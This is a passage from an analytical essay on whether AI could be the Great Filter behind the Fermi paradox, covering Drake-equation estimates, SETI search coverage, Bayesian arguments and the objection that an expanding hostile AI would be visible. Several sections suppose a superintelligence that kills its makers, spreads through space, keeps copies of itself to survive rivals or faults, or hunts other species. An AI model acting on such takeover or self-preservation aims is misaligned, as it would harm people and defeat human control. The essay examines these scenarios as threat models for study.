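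Together the two factors mean that a new technical civilization appears in the Galaxy once a century. If each one transmits for a century or two, one or two will be transmitting at any time. Prantzos's formula for the typical distance between civilizations gives about 57,000 light years when there are two, so a message would take hundreds of times longer to arrive than the civilization that sent it would last.

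### How much depends on L

The table below shows how N changes with L. The first results column uses Garrett's factors. The other two keep his astronomical factor but use lower values for life, intelligence and technology.

| Lifetime L | N if the biological and technical factor is 0.1 | N if it is 0.001 | N if it is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 200 years | 2 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
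| 10,000 years | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 years | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

With Garrett's factors, a lifetime of 10,000 years gives 100 civilizations, and a million years gives 10,000. But the galaxy could also have just one transmitting civilization if civilizations last 10,000 years and arise a hundred times less often than he assumes. If they arise 100,000 times less often, they could last a million years and there would still usually be none. Values of N, the number of transmitting civilizations, that are below 1 can be read as averages over time. Prantzos explains that N = 0.2 describes a galaxy that contains a civilization for a fifth of its history.

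Garrett takes L from his account of AI and uses the equation to convert it into a number of civilizations, N, so the equation is not evidence that L is short. To infer L from N, he would need to know N and have a reliable value for the biological and technical factor, and he has neither.

Short lifetimes would explain the absence of visitors well, provided that nothing survives to carry on. Even expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization that dies after 200 years would have covered only 20 light years. Prantzos finds that at the speeds he considers realistic, below a hundredth of the speed of light, a civilization must expand for more than about a million years to fill the Galaxy. But he draws three possible explanations from this: civilizations may be rare, short-lived or slow to spread. The absence of visitors doesn't favour short lifetimes over the other two.

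### The weight of failed radio searches

Garrett concludes that a short communicative phase is consistent with the failure of SETI surveys to find anything. This is true but only weakly supports his result, because the surveys would very probably have found nothing even if that phase were much longer.

One of the searches Garrett cites covered 11,680 stars. If L is a million years, his factors give 10,000 transmitting civilizations. If these are spread at random over the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, the expected number in the sample is about 0.001. Even if the telescope could have detected every one of them, the search had a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. With only one or two civilizations in the Galaxy, that chance is almost exactly 100 percent. Because finding nothing was nearly certain in both cases, the result gives no real reason to prefer either hypothesis.

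This calculation also overestimates what a search would detect, since a telescope can point at the right star and still miss the signal. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) estimates how much of the radio search space astronomers had covered. It defines that space by eight dimensions: the three of space, plus the signal's strength, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarization. It sets limits on the search, including a maximum distance of about 33,000 light years, frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and signals that repeat at least once a year. A complete search would detect any transmitter within those limits that was as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo, then one of the most powerful transmitters on Earth.

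The major surveys up to 2018 had together covered about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ of this space. If the Earth's oceans represent the whole space, as in the estimate by Tarter's group, that is some 8,000 litres, between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. The fraction depends heavily on where the limits are set, and Wright and colleagues describe some of their choices of limits as arbitrary. They also found that a Breakthrough Listen search of 692 stars could not rule out a network of one-megawatt transmitters filling space at intervals of less than a light year, much closer together than the stars are.

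*A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2020) reports a fraction of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶ from a single survey, almost a hundred times the previous best. In the ocean comparison, this is still only about 270,000 litres.

Garrett acknowledges these limits. He writes that if other civilizations leak radio waves as we do, we would struggle to detect them even around the nearest stars. Stronger directed signals, such as military radar, could be detected from much further away. But if only a handful of civilizations exist, current telescopes see too little of the sky at once to have much chance of catching one. He recommends instruments that can watch nearly the whole sky. This is good advice, but the limits he describes mean that existing surveys can't test his estimate of L.

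Garrett also cites the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations, which is better evidence than the radio silence. He says this absence supports a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries of their emergence. It does suggest that something usually prevents engineering on that scale, but the obstacle could be the origin of life, or something that happens 50,000 years after the invention of radio. The lack of waste heat from such civilizations gives no reason to place the obstacle in the first two centuries.

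### The same sum with a different ending

Garrett's later work shows that the calculation depends little on whether civilizations are destroyed. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett 2025) uses the same two factors of 0.1 and again finds 1 to 2 civilizations, but here the 100 to 200 years are a "detection window", the period in which a civilization uses technology that we can detect. The civilization may survive long afterwards with technology that we can't recognize.

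He models a civilization's technical level K as growing exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only while K is between a lower level, below which its signals are too weak, and an upper level, above which it uses methods unknown to us. The length of the window is then

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumes that technology improves by a factor of a million between the two levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. A doubling time of 25 years gives 500 years, and a doubling time of five years, his estimate for the early AI era, gives 100. For civilizations run by a superintelligence, with α at 1 per year or more, the window falls below 20 years. The factor of a million is a guess, but the window depends only on its logarithm, so a factor of 10¹⁵ would make the window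 only two and a half times as long.

Part of this has already happened on Earth. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, describes how a small number of powerful analogue transmitters dominated the planet's radio emissions from about 1930 to 1990. Many weak digital devices have since replaced them, spreading their signals over wide bands that most searches don't target. Earth's most recognizable radio phase therefore lasted about 60 years, and it ended because engineers developed better technology.

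Here AI makes civilizations hard to detect by speeding up their progress. Garrett states that this explanation does not require self-destruction. It also has gaps: he accepts that large structures would give off waste heat whatever technology they used, and that beacons could keep transmitting after their builders had moved on. But it fits the radio silence as well as his 2024 account, with the same value of N.

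He now seems to prefer it. In an interview for the University of Manchester's *Science or just fiction* (2026), he argues that other civilizations may be thousands or millions of years older than ours and that it would be arrogant to expect to detect them with our "stone age technology". The interviewer calls this his favourite theory. He still cites the 2024 paper, but in *Blink and you'll miss it* he cites it for the possibility that humans will fail to control AI.

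### Keeping the uncertainty

Like most uses of the Drake equation, Garrett's calculation uses a single value for an uncertain factor. He knows that the biological and technical factor could be many orders of magnitude below 0.1, but his result doesn't reflect that uncertainty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence looks paradoxical because of this practice.

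"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with an invented example in which the probability of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range for many simulated galaxies, more than a fifth of them are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, but it doesn't show that several factors can be small at once, which makes their product very small.

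Sandberg and colleagues apply the same method to the real equation in two ways. In the first, they collect published estimates of each factor and recombine them at random, which gives a 30 percent chance that N is below 1. This closely approximates the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy.

They then replace the published estimates with their own assessment of what scientists know. For L, they use a range from 100 to 10 billion years, with equal weight on each power of ten. Garrett's 100 to 200 years is at the bottom of this range and receives less than 4 percent of the weight.

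The most important range is the one for the origin of life. They write the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears as

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

where V is the volume of material in which life could start, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which it starts per unit of volume and time. Each of these is very uncertain. The time could be ten million years or ten billion. The volume could vary by a factor of 10²⁰ or more, because the right chemistry may happen only in thin films with unusually high concentrations of the right molecules. The rate is worse still, since nobody knows by what route chemistry produced the first living things, and small differences in how complex a molecule must be can change the odds enormously. Sandberg and colleagues therefore let the expected number of origins per planet vary with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They centre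 it on one origin per planet, a high value that makes their own conclusion harder to reach.

The mean of N in this model is 27 million civilizations, but the median is 0.32. Before taking account of any observations of the sky, the model gives a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. An empty Galaxy is therefore about as likely as not, so finding one is unsurprising and doesn't require a special mechanism such as an AI filter to explain it.

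They next ask how the silence should change these numbers. The answer depends on what we think astronomers have established:

| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Median f_l | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
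| No Type III civilization in surveyed galaxies | 66% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No permanent settlement has ever reached us | 99.6% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

The searches of nearby stars make a difference of only a few percentage points. The lack of any settlement makes a very large difference, but almost all of it is in the estimate for the origin of life, f_l. This is because f_l is the most uncertain factor, and when a product turns out to be small, the most uncertain factor is the most likely cause. The median for L falls by at most a little over half and stays far above Garrett's 200 years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

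Their figure of 50 powers of ten is a judgment, and another expert could reasonably choose a smaller one. But their conclusion holds even if the assumptions change considerably. If they set every factor except f_l to its most optimistic published value, they still find a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. By their estimate, the silence would become a bad sign for our future only if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten, or if f_c, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turned out to be as uncertain as the origin of life.

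A defender of Garrett could reply that their range for L leaves out his hypothesis. He proposes a common cause that makes nearly all lifetimes short, not that lifetimes vary widely and happen to be short. Someone who takes this seriously should give it a probability of its own. Suppose we give it 10 percent, and also think there is an even chance that the Galaxy would be empty anyway because life is rare. If we then learned for certain that no long-lived civilization had ever arisen near us, the probability of his hypothesis would rise to about 18 percent. So the silence can support the AI filter claim to some extent, but only if the disaster leaves nothing we could see.

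## The objection that a destroying AI would be seen

A superintelligence that kills its makers survives them. If it then gathers energy and materials from other planets and stars, astronomers should be able to see the effects, or its machines should have reached the Solar System long ago. According to the visibility objection, AI therefore can't explain why we have found no sign of alien life, even if it is as dangerous as Garrett and Bailey think.

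### An aside by Hanson

Hanson made the objection in a parenthetical remark in a blog post, which Gregory Lewis quotes in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. Hanson was arguing that even someone who thinks the origin of life was the hard step can't be sure of it, so everyone should allow a substantial chance that a future disaster will destroy our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources in the sky. He added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

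Lewis noted that this follows from Hanson's definition of the filter, because an AI that spreads from star to star counts as a lasting expansion, whatever happened to the species that built it. If many civilizations had fallen to such AIs, we would see the AIs spreading, or one of them would have wiped us out. Lewis described his post as a gentle introduction and referred readers to a longer treatment Katja Grace wrote a couple of years earlier.

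The commenter who reported that people at the Singularity Institute rejected the AI filter claim appears to be Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its co-founders, because someone replied to the commenter as a prominent advocate of the view that hostile AI is the greatest danger. The LessWrong thread, which opens with the comment *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?*, also contains a longer remark of his, copied from Hanson's blog, in which he compares rapid growth of machine intelligence, friendly or not, to molecular nanotechnology. He says both make the filter "more puzzling, not less". Either technology would make it easier to spread through space, so the more plausible it is, the stranger it is that nobody seems to have done so. He didn't think this was strong evidence against such rapid growth, because the filter was already very mysterious.

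Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, made the argument in four sentences in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). An AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before a civilization builds one. Either AI is hard to build, or humanity may be about to build it and the filter must be behind us.

Armstrong's title leaves out a third case, in which species regularly destroy themselves shortly before they would have built AI. Someone in the 2012 thread had already suggested that 99.9 percent of civilizations might do this in the century or so between the nuclear bomb and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. That would be a late filter not caused by AI.

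The idea that AI is the Great Filter persisted despite this objection, even on LessWrong, where Lewis and Armstrong posted. The site's wiki entry *Great filter* lists surviving the creation of AGI among the hard steps that might still be ahead of us.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI outlives its makers.
2. It takes resources from beyond its home planet.
3. We could see this from Earth, or the AI would have reached us.
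4. Many civilizations arose before ours.

If all four are true, destruction by AI does not explain why our universe looks empty, because a universe in which AI generally destroys civilizations would not look that way.

The first two premises need not hold for every AI. If thousands of civilizations each built an AI, a single one that survived and expanded would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

### An AI that dies with its makers

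A weak AI might not outlast the people it killed. In the war Garrett describes, the bombs destroy the computers along with the cities. An AI might also learn to design a fatal virus long before any robot can mine copper, repair a turbine or make a computer chip. If it released the virus at that stage, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running.

But an AI that plans ahead has a strong reason to leave people alone until machines can do their work, and the better it plans, the less likely it is to attack too early. The premise is therefore strong for a superintelligence and much weaker for an AI that plans poorly, or for one that armed forces have connected to their missiles.

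Defenders of the AI filter claim could reply that the destroying AI is a clumsy system, able to kill everybody but unable to look after itself. They would then have to explain why nearly every civilization dies while its machines are at that stage. Garrett and Bailey argue that AI will improve itself very quickly, which would shorten the stage and make this harder to explain.

### Reasons to leave home

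An AI could also survive and have no use for another star. A participant in the 2012 thread imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates the pleasure centres of every brain, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts down, having achieved its goal. Someone replied that an AI which maximizes its chance of success is never quite finished, since something might have gone wrong without its noticing. If probes take few resources, it has reason to send some out to check. Another participant thought instrumental convergence so strong that designers would have to build in a penalty to stop an AI from gathering resources. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) compares a civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy people to one that wants only to spread. The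 first can also colonize at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can get to, and turn to happiness afterwards, so the two would look much the same from outside for most of their history. These replies are convincing for an AI whose goal has no natural end, or one that tries to be as certain as possible of success, but not for an AI that stops when the result is good enough, and nobody knows how many hostile AIs would be of that kind.

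An AI that wanted to spread to other stars could do so only if interstellar travel were possible. One commenter suggested that an industrial economy able to maintain itself, with all its mining, recycling and energy production, might never fit into a starship. Another pointed out that humans had already sent a probe out of the Solar System with 1970s technology. That shows that leaving is possible, but the probe can't build anything, so it doesn't show that a colony is possible. Hanson's self-reproducing machines of less than a kilogram would solve the problem, but nobody has built one.

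If machines that copy themselves are possible, an expansion could start with just one. For comparison, Centauri Dreams (2013), a site about interstellar flight, mentions research suggesting that fewer than 100 people may have been enough to settle the islands of Polynesia, and likewise the New World.

If settling other star systems is impossible, with or without AI, that doesn't help the AI filter claim much. There would be no interstellar colonies or engineered galaxies even if every civilization coexisted with its AI for a billion years, so the claim would be needed only to explain the radio silence.

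An AI that couldn't travel might even have a reason to transmit. A participant in the thread, citing work by D. Carrigan, described an AI that sends out plans for a copy of itself for others to build. Each copy would turn its planet into another transmitter, so natural selection would favour such messages, and they ought to be the most common signals in the sky.

### Arrival and visibility

Within our own Galaxy, the AI would have had time to get here, so the objection depends little on telescopes. At a tenth of the speed of light, its machines could cross the Galaxy in about a million years. If earlier civilizations arose at random times over the last five billion years, only one in 5,000 would have arisen within the last million, too recently for its AI to have reached every star. With Tipler's slower estimate of 300 million years to colonize the Galaxy, the share that arose too recently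 is still only 6 percent.

Hanson doesn't think the Earth's position would have protected it from colonists. He expects them to use nearly all the matter and energy they can economically reach, including "backwater" systems like ours. If a disaster destroyed one colony, others would soon try again. In the end, only another expansion of similarly advanced life should be able to stop them.

Part of Hanson's reasoning may not apply to AI. He expects colonists to vary widely because they can't control one another without faster-than-light travel, so some should be willing to use a star system that others had left alone. Copies of a single AI might vary much less, especially if each copy tries to preserve its goals. If the original had decided to spare inhabited planets, all the copies might do the same. This would be a quiet AI, but a defender of the AI filter claim would need to explain why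 AIs that killed their own makers would spare everyone else's planets.

AIs in other galaxies would have further to travel to reach us, so whether we could see them matters more. *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (2014), an article on Phys.org, argues that any civilization that kept growing at anything like the human pace would soon, by cosmic standards, become visible to our telescopes, even if nothing can travel faster than light. The infrared surveys support this, except for machinery that runs very cold.

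Another doubt about the objection is that anyone who studies the sky lives on a planet that no AI has taken apart. One commenter compared the objection to saying that giant asteroids can't be the filter because we don't see any smashing into the Earth and making us extinct.

How far this comparison holds depends on how fast the AI expands. If it starts at a distance d and spreads at a fraction β of the speed of light c, people at that distance can see it coming for a time

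$$t = \frac{d}{c}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

A destroying AI's light and machines both spread outwards as spheres, and a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. If the machines travel at a fraction β of the speed of light, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, they have reached β³ of the volume that the light has reached. Observers in the remaining 1 − β³ could see the AI and still be alive.

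| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Warning time from 100,000 light years away | Share of the places reached by its light that the AI has not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 0.3% |

The asteroid comparison fails if the AI spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, because observers almost everywhere it was visible would have a long time to see it before it arrived. We see no such AI.

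The objection is much weaker if the AI expands at close to the speed of light, and the comment *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* uses this to explain the silence. The commenter estimates that humanity will have less than 200 years between becoming detectable and building a superintelligence. An AI expanding at 0.999 of the speed of light would reach the far side of the Galaxy only 100 years after the light from its launch. A young civilization would then hardly ever see another one, however many there were. A reply in the thread was that hardly any young civilizations would be left by now. If a new one appears in the Galaxy every century, as Garrett supposes, the first to release such an AI would have closed the Galaxy to newcomers within about 100,000 years, when at most a thousand or so others had appeared. Nearly everyone who ever looked at an empty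 sky would have done so early in the Galaxy's history, but the Earth formed billions of years after many other planets. The commenter admitted that this was worrying and could only ask whether we really are late, which we are, by a wide margin, if civilizations are as common as Garrett supposes.

The explanation also depends on difficult engineering. Its supporters couldn't agree on how a probe would slow down on arrival, and one of them expected thin matter in space to pulverize anything moving so fast. Even if the explanation works, it doesn't make AI a filter, because the AI's speed would hide it whether or not it had killed anyone. As the same comment grants, the sky would look just as empty if every civilization survived the invention of AI and then spread at that speed.

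### Whether anyone came before us

There are enough old stars. Bostrom's *Where Are They?* infers from astronomers' discoveries that the observable universe contains vast numbers of planetary systems, many of them much older than ours. Hanson's *Beware future filters* (2010) counts more than 10²⁰ visible stars billions of years old, none of which has given rise to a visible interstellar civilization.

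But the existence of old stars doesn't show that there were old civilizations. If life starts on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰, there were probably no civilizations before us and no AIs to see. This doubt is serious because Sandberg and colleagues gave a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe before they took any observations of the sky into account.

A defender of the AI filter claim can't answer the objection by supposing that there were no earlier civilizations, because the claim needs them too. Without them, the sky would be empty whatever AI does to its makers. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization a century, the Galaxy would have produced 50 million in the last five billion years, so his own figures supply the objection's last premise, that earlier civilizations existed.

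The same goes for a suggestion in the 2012 thread that murderous AIs may exist too far away for them ever to reach us or for us to reach them. This could well be true, but if the nearest other civilization is that far away, civilizations are extremely rare, and their rarity already explains why we see none.

### What an empty sky does to the odds

A small calculation shows how much the objection takes away. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone considers three hypotheses equally likely:

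- Civilizations are common, and each falls to an AI that then expands.
- Civilizations are common, and each falls to something that leaves no visible trace.
- Civilizations are rare.

The second and third both predict an empty sky, so they give it a probability of 1. The first predicts a sky full of machines. To allow for the chance that one of the premises is wrong, or that we have been very unlucky, suppose it gives an empty sky a probability of 0.01. After we look and find the sky empty, Bayes' theorem gives the first hypothesis a probability of

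$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.01}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1} = \frac{0.01}{2.01} \approx 0.005$$

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, and fall to an expanding AI | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Common, and fall to something silent | 33.3% | 1 | 49.75% |
| Rare | 33.3% | 1 | 49.75% |

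The probability of the expanding AI hypothesis drops from one in three to one in 200. The number that matters most is 0.01, which is invented for the example. Someone with more doubts about the premises could choose 0.1, which would give a probability of about 5 percent. Someone who thinks that such AIs would escape notice half the time would use 0.5 and get 20 percent. The probability would stay at one in three only for someone who thinks an empty sky is just as likely with expanding AIs as without them.

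Even if someone initially gives the expanding-AI hypothesis a 90 percent probability and the other two hypotheses 5 percent each, seeing an empty sky lowers the 90 percent to about 8 percent.

The calculation does not distinguish between the other two hypotheses, since both predicted what we see. AI therefore remains a possible explanation under the second one, if it is destroyed along with its makers or outlives them without being detectable. It would then be one candidate among many, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and anything else that could end a civilization without leaving a trace. It would also have to be undetectable in practically every case, because a few exceptions would turn the second hypothesis into the first.

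### A deadly AI in an empty universe

If civilizations are rare, AI may still kill almost all of them. Lewis gives an example in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. A planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and an intelligent species might then have one chance in ten of surviving the invention of AI. The first probability is low enough to explain the empty sky, so we can learn nothing about the second by observing the sky. A commenter thought the post should have made the weaker claim that unfriendly AI can't be the *only* great filter. We may have passed one filter already, and AI could be another that is very likely to kill us. To find out whether it is, we would have to study how such an AI would work.

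The silence does count against believing both that most of the filter is still ahead and that we are likely to build a hostile AI that spreads through space. If most of the filter is ahead, many civilizations have reached our stage and almost none have started an expansion, either under their own control or under an AI's. Hanson's 2010 post gives a way to estimate our own chance. The filter is at least twenty factors of ten. If even a tenth of those factors lie ahead, at least two remain, so our chance of starting a visible expansion is below 1 percent. A hostile AI that spread through space would be a visible expansion, so the chance that we will build one must then be below 1 percent too.

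Lewis concludes that the more confident people are in a late filter, the less they should worry about an AI that expands. Those who think such an AI is the main danger should believe that most of the filter is behind us. Someone replied to Yudkowsky that a late filter would mean some unidentified risk is much more likely to destroy us than a runaway AI is. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have believed in such a risk. A later comment in the exchange, apparently his, reads: "I suspect, and certainly hope, that there's actually a hidden rarity factor."

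## Whether the two papers and their press coverage answer the objection

Garrett and Bailey both expect a hostile AI to be able to leave its planet, so both need to explain why we see no such machines. Neither names the visibility objection. Garrett says almost nothing about what happens to the AI, while in Bailey's account it goes out to hunt other species.

### Garrett's missing survivor

Garrett describes two endings, but only the nuclear war explains why we see no machines, because it destroys them along with their makers. If the war is as final as he supposes, we should expect to find no sign of either.

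But Garrett leaves the war out of his abstract, where he proposes that the rapid development of AI, "culminating in" superintelligence, could be the filter. In that scenario, the AI would kill its makers, manage without them, and have the planet to itself with its computers still running. He doesn't describe what it would do next.

He comes close when he compares his proposal with the results of searches. He writes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread through the Galaxy even if the journeys were long and the environment harsh, and that many people expect the first aliens we meet to be machines. He then says that the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations reinforces the idea of a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries.

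These two points conflict. If superintelligences outlive their makers and travel well, then the more civilizations they destroy, the more machine-filled galaxies we should find. The absence of such galaxies is evidence that superintelligences rarely destroy and outlive their makers. It could still support a filter that stops both the machines and their makers, as a nuclear war might, or one that acts before either exists.

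Garrett's comparison of AI with space settlement has a similar gap. He expects AI to outpace settlement because settlement is slow, but several of the obstacles he lists, such as the medical and behavioural problems, come from sending people. A superintelligence would still need energy and materials, but it wouldn't need air, food or a way to govern colonists. An AI that replaced a biological species would therefore face a shorter delay before it could settle other planets.

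Garrett's own dates suggest an even shorter delay. He mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a programme to send very light electronic craft to the nearest star, and thinks the first successful attempts might come before the end of this century, perhaps with AI on board. That is within the 100 to 200 years he expects a civilization to last. A craft of a few grams couldn't build anything on arrival, so it wouldn't start a colony. But a superintelligence that appeared around 2040, as Garrett expects, might not have to wait long for the means to leave.

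Garrett may care mainly about conscious life. He ends the paper by worrying about whether consciousness will last in the universe, and he cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes superintelligent machines as non-conscious. If nobody is left to experience anything, we might well say a civilization has ended. But a machine without consciousness could still surround a star with solar collectors, and astronomers could detect the heat.

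### A second failure

Garrett's best defence would be that the superintelligence also fails, soon after its makers. He seems to assume this in his conclusion, where he refers to disasters that end both a biological and a post-biological civilization, but he gives no argument for it. The only disaster in the paper that destroys the machines is the war, which he places before superintelligence arrives.

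We can estimate how soon the second failure would have to come. In the comments on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article about Garrett's paper, a reader suggested that the Drake equation should take account of the lifetime of a superintelligence. With Garrett's other factors, that gives

$$N \approx 0.01 \, (L + s \, L_A)$$

where s is the share of civilizations whose AI survives them, and L_A is the number of years for which such an AI stays detectable. Suppose that one AI in a hundred survives and that each survivor is detectable for a million years. The Galaxy would then contain about 100 of them, compared with the one or two civilizations that Garrett calculates. To keep the number of AIs below one, the product of s and L_A must be less than 100 years. If every superintelligence outlived its makers, each would have to fail or disappear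 from view within a century on average.

Today's radio searches would probably miss a hundred machines that stayed at home and transmitted, so this calculation alone doesn't contradict any observation. But it shows that Garrett's result depends far more on the fate of the AI than on the fate of its makers. The equation also has no term for colonies, so an AI that spread would make the problem much worse.

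Garrett could extend his argument about military rivalry to explain what would destroy superintelligences so reliably. If several emerged at about the same time and fought, they might destroy one another along with the industry they all depended on. But one of them might win, and any that foresaw the war would have a strong reason to put a copy of itself elsewhere. Alternatively, an AI that keeps rewriting its own code might eventually introduce a fault it can't repair. That might be fatal if only one copy existed, but an AI that understood the danger could keep older versions.

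Either kind of failure would also have to happen before the AI had self-maintaining machinery elsewhere. Garrett argues that colonies protect a species because a disaster on one planet doesn't reach the others. Colonies would protect a superintelligence for the same reason.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites Garrett's proposal and describes self-replicating machines as a near-term technology, emerging on Earth within a century of radio. He thinks they may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to become practical within about fifty years. These are optimistic forecasts from an engineer who works on such machines. If he is roughly right, a superintelligence would have to ruin itself within decades of its makers' death.

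Garrett would therefore need a cause of failure that affects nearly every superintelligence, acts quickly, and is no easier for a very intelligent system to avoid. I don't think an appeal to the general danger of AI can supply such a cause.

 His emphasis on how capable such an AI would be makes a suitable cause harder to find.

### Bailey's travelling AI

Bailey expects an advanced AI to seek resources because of instrumental convergence, even if it has no inborn urge to conquer. He thinks it might look for them on other planets, including Earth, and warns that we may be unwise to signal our existence to it.

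He then suggests that the Great Filter could be the AI of whichever species built one first, "now moving through the cosmos extinguishing any biological competitors who make themselves known". This differs from the rest of his paper, in which each species is destroyed by its own AI.

The new version is better in that Bailey no longer needs the same accident to happen on every planet. But the hunter must still be somewhere, and Bailey doesn't explain why we haven't seen it.

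His reason for expecting the AI to be hostile makes this difficult. An AI that seeks resources wherever it can find them should mine asteroids and collect starlight, whether or not any nearby civilization has radio. Machinery on that scale gives off heat, which could reveal it. A hunter could avoid detection by staying small and using little energy, but it would then pass up most of the resources that supposedly motivate it.

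It is also odd that the AI hunts only biological competitors. By Bailey's account, a technical species is likely to produce its own AI, which would be a much more dangerous rival. The hunter should want to destroy a species before it builds one, or else be ready to fight the AI that replaces it. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article asked whether a surviving superintelligence would try to merge with a new one or exterminate the civilization building it. Bailey doesn't discuss what happens when two such AIs meet.

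### The berserker hypothesis

The idea of machines that hunt living things across the Galaxy is much older than Bailey's paper. It is called the berserker hypothesis, after Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* science fiction stories, which date from the 1960s. As an answer to the Fermi paradox, it holds that we find no signs of other civilizations because such machines destroy those they detect.

Ellery gives a strategic argument for building self-replicating probes. Suppose two civilizations discover each other and neither knows whether the other will attack. If they will interact only once, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each therefore has a reason to strike first. To do that, a civilization must know who is out there, which requires exploring the Galaxy thoroughly, and self-replicating probes are the most efficient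 way to do so.

This argument differs from Bailey's because fear, rather than a need for resources, drives the hunters and gives them a reason to be quiet. It is related to the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilizations hide because they fear one another. The argument's weakness is that it assumes a single encounter. Two civilizations that expected to deal with each other for thousands of years might do better by cooperating, and a failed attack would leave a surviving enemy.

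Such hunters might be in the Solar System without our knowledge, since nobody can yet rule out small, inactive machines. Ellery thinks that signs of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon instead, where a probe might have built nuclear reactors from local materials and left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. The lack of traces is therefore a weaker objection to berserkers that only watch and wait than to Bailey's AI, which also seeks resources.

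It is harder to explain why they have left the Earth alone. Perhaps our signals haven't reached them, or they are still on their way. A hunter at a distance of d light years hears a signal after d years and then needs d/β years to arrive, where β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Strong broadcasts from the Earth began around 1930, so by 2026 a hunter could have arrived only from within

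$$d = \frac{96}{1 + 1/\beta}$$

light years.

| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Farthest a hunter could have come from by 2026 | Time to reach a species 100 light years away after it begins to transmit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 light year | 10,100 years |
| 0.1 | 9 light years | 1,100 years |
| 0.5 | 32 light years | 300 years |
| 0.99 | 48 light years | 201 years |

Hunters travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have reached us by now only from a handful of the nearest stars. Our survival since 1930 is therefore poor evidence against hunters that live further away. It would be weak evidence in any case, because a species can ask whether hunters exist only before they attack it.

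But distant hunters would be ineffective. At the same speed, they would need 1,100 years to reach a species 100 light years away, and by then it might have sent out machines of its own. To catch nearly every civilization in time, the hunters would have to wait near every planet where one might appear. A hunter that close to the Earth would have detected our radio signals almost at once and had most of a century to act.

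It needn't have waited for radio signals, either. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, which a good telescope could detect from another star, for more than two billion years. Sterilizing a planet of microbes would be an easier way to prevent rivals than fighting a species that has nuclear weapons. The theses about AI goals that Bailey borrows from Bostrom give no reason to expect the hunters to attack only technology, as a defender might claim they do.

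The berserker hypothesis answers the visibility objection in one respect, because hunters could keep the Galaxy empty of other civilizations while remaining very hard to see. To do this, they would need an unusual set of goals in which they are willing to kill any technical species but have almost no use for its planet or star. Bailey argues for an AI with nearly the opposite goals.

### Replies and later papers

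*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) replies to Garrett more directly. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that AI might destroy civilizations, but he argues that the Fermi paradox becomes stronger once AI exists. For him, the important threshold is the ability to run and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from biological beings. A civilization that passes it can send out machines with so few resources that it becomes hard to explain why no civilization ever did.

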